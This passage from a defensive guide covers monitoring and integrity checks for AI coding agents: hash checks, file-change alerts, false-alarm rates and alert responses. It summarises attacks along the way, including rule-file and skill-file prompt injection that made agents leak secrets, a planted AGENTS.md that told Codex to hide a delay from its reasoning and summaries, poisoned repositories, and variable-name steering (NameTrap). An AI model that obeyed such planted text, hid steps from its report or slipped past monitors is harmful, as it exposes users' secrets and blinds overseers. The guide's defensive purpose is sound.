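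| Compare a hash of every installed file with the approved copy | Detects a change | Detects a change | Detects it |

The last check extends the hash list for agent configuration to cover the programs that the configuration starts. Like the configuration check, it has to run before each session. It is practical only for a frozen installation, because an ordinary launcher would trigger an alert at every rebuild. Files that a program creates while running, such as caches, need a separate folder or an exemption.

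A single plugin may need more than one of these checks. Suppose a fixed version of Claude Code installs a plugin and confirms its commit. If the plugin declares an MCP server that starts through uvx, the declaration matches what the reviewer approved, but the server's dependencies can still change every few days. The reviewer therefore also has to find the package that the declaration refers to and freeze it.

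A plugin version can be approved and pass all of these checks and still be unsafe. Red Hat's guide describes Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace, which read rule files from the project folder and passed their content to the model through a trusted channel. Anyone who could place a file in a repository could therefore influence the agent of any Hookify user who opened that repository. Pluto Security tried five such files against Claude Opus 4.6, and all five led the model to leak secrets. The genuine plugin worked this way, so verifying it would not have prevented the leaks. Anthropic closed the report because the user had trusted the folder.

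A malicious skill can also pass every check if the reviewer overlooks a few sentences in it. The blog post on the plugin format cites tests by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 malicious skill files, which succeeded about 96% of the time against Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time against Qwen Code. Red Hat considers skill files the one part of a plugin with no automated defence and advises reviewing them as carefully as code that runs with full permissions. Warning signs include instructions to read files unrelated to the skill's purpose, to send data to an outside address, or to leave a step out of the report to the user.

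## Alerting on unexpected changes

Hash lists and pins are checks that run at set moments, such as the start of a session or an install. A monitor covers the time in between and raises an alert when a file changes unexpectedly. NVIDIA recommends such alerts without defining "unexpected". A monitor needs a definition, because files in a software project change all day. For each file, someone has to write down which process may change it, when, and through which review:

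| File | Who or what may change it | When | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md, hooks, MCP declarations | git, or the owner's text editor | Between agent sessions | Approval by the file's owner |
| Lockfile | The package manager, or git | During a task that concerns dependencies | Approval of each new package |
| Source code | The agent, git, or any developer | At any time | Ordinary code review |
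| .zshrc | The developer's text editor | Outside agent sessions | None |

The malicious AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's demonstration violates every condition in the first row, because a program under development wrote it in the middle of a session without anyone's approval. A developer who drafts a new AGENTS.md in a text editor violates only the approval condition, so the alert can wait until the pull request. The row for source code permits almost any change, so a monitor that ignores content can't distinguish a harmful edit to auth.py from a useful one.

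Few instruction files contain this information. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined 3,387 of them from 1,000 GitHub repositories. Averaged across four file formats, 18.8% named an owner or contact and 26.6% explained when to update the file. A team should keep its expectations outside these files anyway, because an agent that can edit AGENTS.md could also edit any expectations written there.

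### Three sources of evidence

The operating system can notify a monitor whenever a program creates, changes, renames or deletes a file. On Linux, the older inotify interface reports the change but not the process responsible, while the newer fanotify also gives the process ID. macOS has a framework for security tools that identifies the program and its code signature. The monitor should also record the parent and grandparent processes. A test program's name alone doesn't show whether an agent ran it, but if its parent is a shell started by Codex, the test belongs to an agent session.

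File events don't record why a program wrote to a file or whether anyone approved the change. They usually don't include the new text either, so the monitor has to read the file, which may have changed again by then. A monitor on a developer's laptop also receives no events from a container on a vendor's servers, where Codex ran in NVIDIA's demonstration.

Version control provides the exact lines that changed, and the pull request shows who approved them. But the planted AGENTS.md was untracked, meaning nobody had added it to git, and an ordinary `git diff` omits untracked files. `git status` lists them unless one of the project's ignore rules matches, so a monitor should ask for ignored files too. Git also doesn't track its own hooks folder or anything outside the repository, such as `.zshrc`. Whoever creates a commit can enter any name and date, which is how the Miasma attacker could backdate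 a change to 2020. The hosting service's record of which account pushed the commit, and when, is better evidence.

The third source is the harness's log of the agent's tool calls. It connects a change to the task the user gave, which the other two can't do. However, its record of a test run includes the command and its output but not the files the test wrote. The harness has to write the log itself, in a place the agent can't edit, rather than rely on the agent's account of its work. NVIDIA's planted rules told Codex to omit the delay from its reasoning steps as well as its summaries, so a monitor that relied on the model's explanations could have missed it.

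The sources complement each other:

| Change | File events | Version control | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test creates AGENTS.md | File, time and process | An untracked file | Only the test command |
| A developer's git pull replaces AGENTS.md | A write by git | Changed lines and any approval | Nothing |
| The agent weakens a check in auth.py | A write by the agent | Changed lines | The edit and the task |
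| An installer changes .zshrc | File, time and process | Nothing | Only the install command |
| A remote MCP server changes its answers | Nothing | Nothing | The new answers |

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary edits, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose twenty developers each receive fifty changes to monitored files a week, which makes 1,000 honest changes. An attacker makes one hostile change every ten weeks, and the monitor detects 95% of hostile changes. The share of alerts that are real is

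*dh* / (*dh* + *fn*),

where *d* is the detection rate, *h* the number of hostile changes a week, *f* the false-alarm rate and *n* the number of honest changes a week. The false-alarm rate has by far the largest effect:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a week | Real alerts a week | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 0.095 | About 0.5% |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.095 | About 16% |

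At a 2% false-alarm rate, the team investigates about 200 false alarms in the ten weeks it takes for one attack to arrive. If each takes ten minutes, that is 33 hours of work, and people who have dismissed 200 alerts may well dismiss the next one. At 0.05%, the team would investigate about five false alarms, which would take less than an hour. Detecting every attack would hardly help at the 2% rate, because only about 0.5% of alerts would be real.

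To cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.05%, the monitor has to clear 39 of every 40 false alarms without involving a person. It could plausibly do this by using the review record and checking which process made each change. When AGENTS.md changes, the monitor can check whether git wrote the file and whether the content matches the version that the file's owner most recently approved. If both are true, it records the change without raising an alert. If a test wrote the file, it raises an alert.

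Checking which process changed a file and checking whether its content was approved are each insufficient alone. An attacker with a stolen token can push a change that reaches every developer through git, so the change comes from an expected process even though nobody approved the content. If the monitor accepted any previously approved version, a hostile program could restore an old file with a known weakness. When the agent is built into an editor, the process may also not reveal who made a change, because the same program may write the file for both the developer and the agent. The agent's log can show which of them made the edit, since only the agent's edits appear as tool calls.

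Clearing alerts automatically also suppresses alerts for hostile changes that an owner has approved by mistake. If this reduced detection from 95% to 60%, about 11% of alerts would still be real at the lower false-alarm rate, but the monitor would miss 40% of attacks.

### How often agent configuration changes

Most instruction files rarely change. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that, of 155 AGENTS.md files, 50% had never changed, 23% had changed once and 21% had changed two to seven times. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) describe such files as actively maintained, but they also found few changes per file. Of the Codex instruction files they studied, 59.4% had more than one commit, a count that apparently includes the commit that created the file. Across 2,303 files for Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, they found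 10,659 commits, an average of fewer than five per file.

The changes come in bursts, with a median gap between commits of about a day for Codex and Claude Code files and about three days for Copilot files. An alert for any file that changes twice in a week would therefore mostly flag normal work.

At this pace, a small team could manually review every change to its instruction files. The 1,000 weekly changes in the example are more typical of a monitor that also covers source code and lockfiles, or of one that counts file events. A single commit causes twenty events when twenty developers pull it, and switching branches rewrites files without any new commit. It makes sense to keep the strict rules for agent configuration separate, so that alerts about source code don't bury the few about a hook or an AGENTS.md file.

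The studies also indicate which warning signs would fail:

- **The meaning of the instructions changed.** In a sample of 100 later commits, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 92 added, corrected or removed instructions. Ignoring edits to formatting would therefore remove few false alarms.
- **An agent made the change.** The maintenance data in Shanto and colleagues' study come from 943 pull requests that coding agents submitted, so agents edit instruction files in the course of ordinary work.
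- **Code changed at the same time.** About 65% of the recorded updates to CLAUDE.md were planned changes that came in the same pull request as changes to code.
- **Two instruction files disagree.** Some projects have both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, and a monitor could compare them. But in 62 of 386 pairs of matching sections (16.1%), the guidance differed in ways that could affect an agent's behaviour. In Dawarich, an application for recording location history, one file tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with one tool and the other file names a different tool.

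Who made the change is a more useful sign. Shanto and colleagues found that the typical instruction file had a single contributor, and the most active contributor made about 90% of the recorded changes. An edit by anyone other than the main contributor is therefore unusual enough to check, although this won't catch an attacker who has stolen that contributor's token. Their data cover only pull requests in one dataset, so some files may have had other contributors who committed directly.

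### An alert after the file has loaded

An agent can read a file moments after the file changes. If a person responds to the alert ten minutes later, an agent that runs thirty commands a minute will have run 300 more. The alert limits the damage only if it stops the session automatically or leads someone to discard what the session produced.

Restoring the old AGENTS.md isn't enough, because the planted text is still in the model's context. The agent may also have copied it elsewhere. In NVIDIA's demonstration it wrote a second injection into a source file, which would have remained after someone deleted the first. A safer response replaces the whole environment:

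1. The monitor stops the harness and every process it has started.
2. It saves the changed file, the file events and the agent's log for the investigation.
3. The team replaces any credentials that the session could reach.
4. The team builds a new sandbox from the approved configuration and a commit that predates the change.
5. Someone reviews all the work that the session produced after the change, or throws it away.

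Stopping a session over a false alarm disrupts legitimate work. At the illustrative 2% rate, this would happen twenty times a week, and developers would soon turn the monitor off. At the 0.05% rate, it would happen once a fortnight. Automatic stops therefore suit events that legitimate work almost never causes, such as a test writing an instruction file during a session. Projects that develop tools for agents may have tests that do this and would need an exception. A person can review weaker signs, as long as nobody merges the session's work before the review is done.

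No response to an alert is fast enough to stop a hook that runs when a session opens, like the ones Miasma planted, so the harness has to compare the hook with its approved version before running it.

### Warnings from the agent

The agent may notice an attack itself and warn the user. In an August 2026 study of poisoned repositories, Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their 1,920 runs covered every combination of 20 projects, four tasks, four phrasings of the request, three sets of skills and rules, and two placements of the malicious code. The code was either in a file that the task uses or in a script hidden deeper in the project, which that file called.

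A second model read the transcripts and counted a run as a warning if the agent explicitly identified the malicious content. It disagreed with human judges on only six of 192 transcripts.

| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |

Running the tests was the most dangerous task and produced few warnings, even when the agent had read the malicious file. Among runs without extra skills or rules in which it had read the file, the agent warned in only 11.3% of test runs, compared with 35.7% of set-up runs. In one pair of runs on the axios library, the agent setting up the project inspected the build settings, found a suspicious hook and warned the user before anything ran. The agent running the tests read a poisoned test file, treated it as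 part of the test harness, and kept repairing and rerunning the tests.

Written security rules raised the warning rate from 10.1% to 14.8%, but the warnings often came while the malicious code was running or after it had finished. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, which could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the harness block further actions as soon as the agent raises a warning. That would prevent later damage, but it can't recover a secret that has already left the computer. Preventing the theft requires inspection before the command runs, and the team suggests doing this for test and configuration files.

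Every repository in the study was poisoned, so the results don't show how often an agent would warn about a harmless project. The arithmetic above applies here too, and a harness that stops at every warning could interrupt a lot of legitimate work. The study also tested only one kind of harm, data theft, and let the agents act without approval.

### AI reviewers of pull requests

Monitoring file events and process names can't detect harmful code in an expected edit, so a reviewer has to read the code. NVIDIA expects that human reviewers won't keep pace with agents and recommends dedicated security agents that audit AI-generated pull requests and flag suspicious patterns, such as time delays. Programs use delays for many good reasons, such as waiting before they retry a failed request, so alerting on every delay would produce mostly false alarms. A model could judge whether a delay makes sense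 in context, such as a five-minute pause at the start of a greeting program.

Text written by an attacker can mislead a reviewing model, as it misled the summariser in NVIDIA's demonstration. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that the text around a change could lead AI reviewers, including Claude Code and CodeRabbit, to accept code that reintroduced known vulnerabilities.

A team can limit what an attacker gains by misleading an AI reviewer. If the reviewer can block changes but never approve them, a persuasive comment can at worst keep it from blocking a bad change, and the pull request still needs a person's approval. This works only if that person doesn't assume that an unblocked change is safe. The reviewer also needs no write access, and no credentials beyond those for reading the code. The team could remove the description, commit message and comments before the reviewer sees the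 change, but the reviewer then couldn't check whether the code does what the description claims.

### NameTrap: steering an agent with variable names

Removing all the prose still leaves the names of variables and functions. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *NameTrap* that these names alone can lead an agent to write insecure code. The altered file contains no instruction and no vulnerable statement, and it works exactly as before. Its names suggest that some check is unnecessary, for example because the data has already passed it. An agent that follows the project's conventions, as it normally should, then leaves the check out of the code it adds.

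The team took Python files from 31 popular GitHub projects and removed lines that security scanners had flagged, leaving gaps for an agent to fill. They kept only files that agents had completed ten times without introducing the target weakness. An attacking agent then renamed variables and functions, had a fresh session complete each version, and stopped when a completion contained the weakness. The four target weaknesses included unsafe system commands and outdated cryptography.

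The renamed files led to the target weakness in 22.5% to 56.0% of attempts across six agents using the open model Qwen-3.5-27B. The average was about 31%, compared with 12% for random names and 7% for neutral ones. Results varied widely between models. In the agent OpenCode, the rate was 5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 75% for Gemma-4-31B.

These rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary project. The files had gaps exactly where a security decision was needed, and the attacking agent kept only names that had already worked once. In most tests, the model being tested had also prepared the file. But the names often worked on other models too. For unsafe system commands, files prepared with one model produced the weakness at least once in 171 of 261 pairings with a different model. The ten models were mostly small or open ones, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

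Adding a sentence that told the agent to avoid known types of vulnerability barely helped. The average success rate across 30 agent-model pairs fell from 22.3% to 19.2%, but the rate rose for 15 of the pairs.

A monitor would be unlikely to raise an alert. An attacker could submit the new names as a code cleanup, and a maintainer might approve them because all the tests pass. Git would then deliver the approved file to every developer. Chang and colleagues also ran three AI reviewers and four conventional scanners on the renamed files, and none reported the target weakness because the insecure code didn't exist yet.

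Scanning the code after the agent has written it gives a different result. Chang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Bandit or Semgrep, two conventional scanners, reported the target weakness in the finished file. Running both scanners on every pull request would have flagged every successful attack in the study, regardless of the names used. They recommend scanning all generated code before anyone commits it and recording which outside files influenced each edit, so that reviewers can trace a weakness to its source.

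The perfect score follows from how the study defined success, and it doesn't cover weaknesses that the two scanners can't recognise. The scanners look for known dangerous patterns. A change that raises the limit on login attempts from 5 to 9 matches none of them, and only someone who knows why the limit was 5 can tell that the change is wrong.
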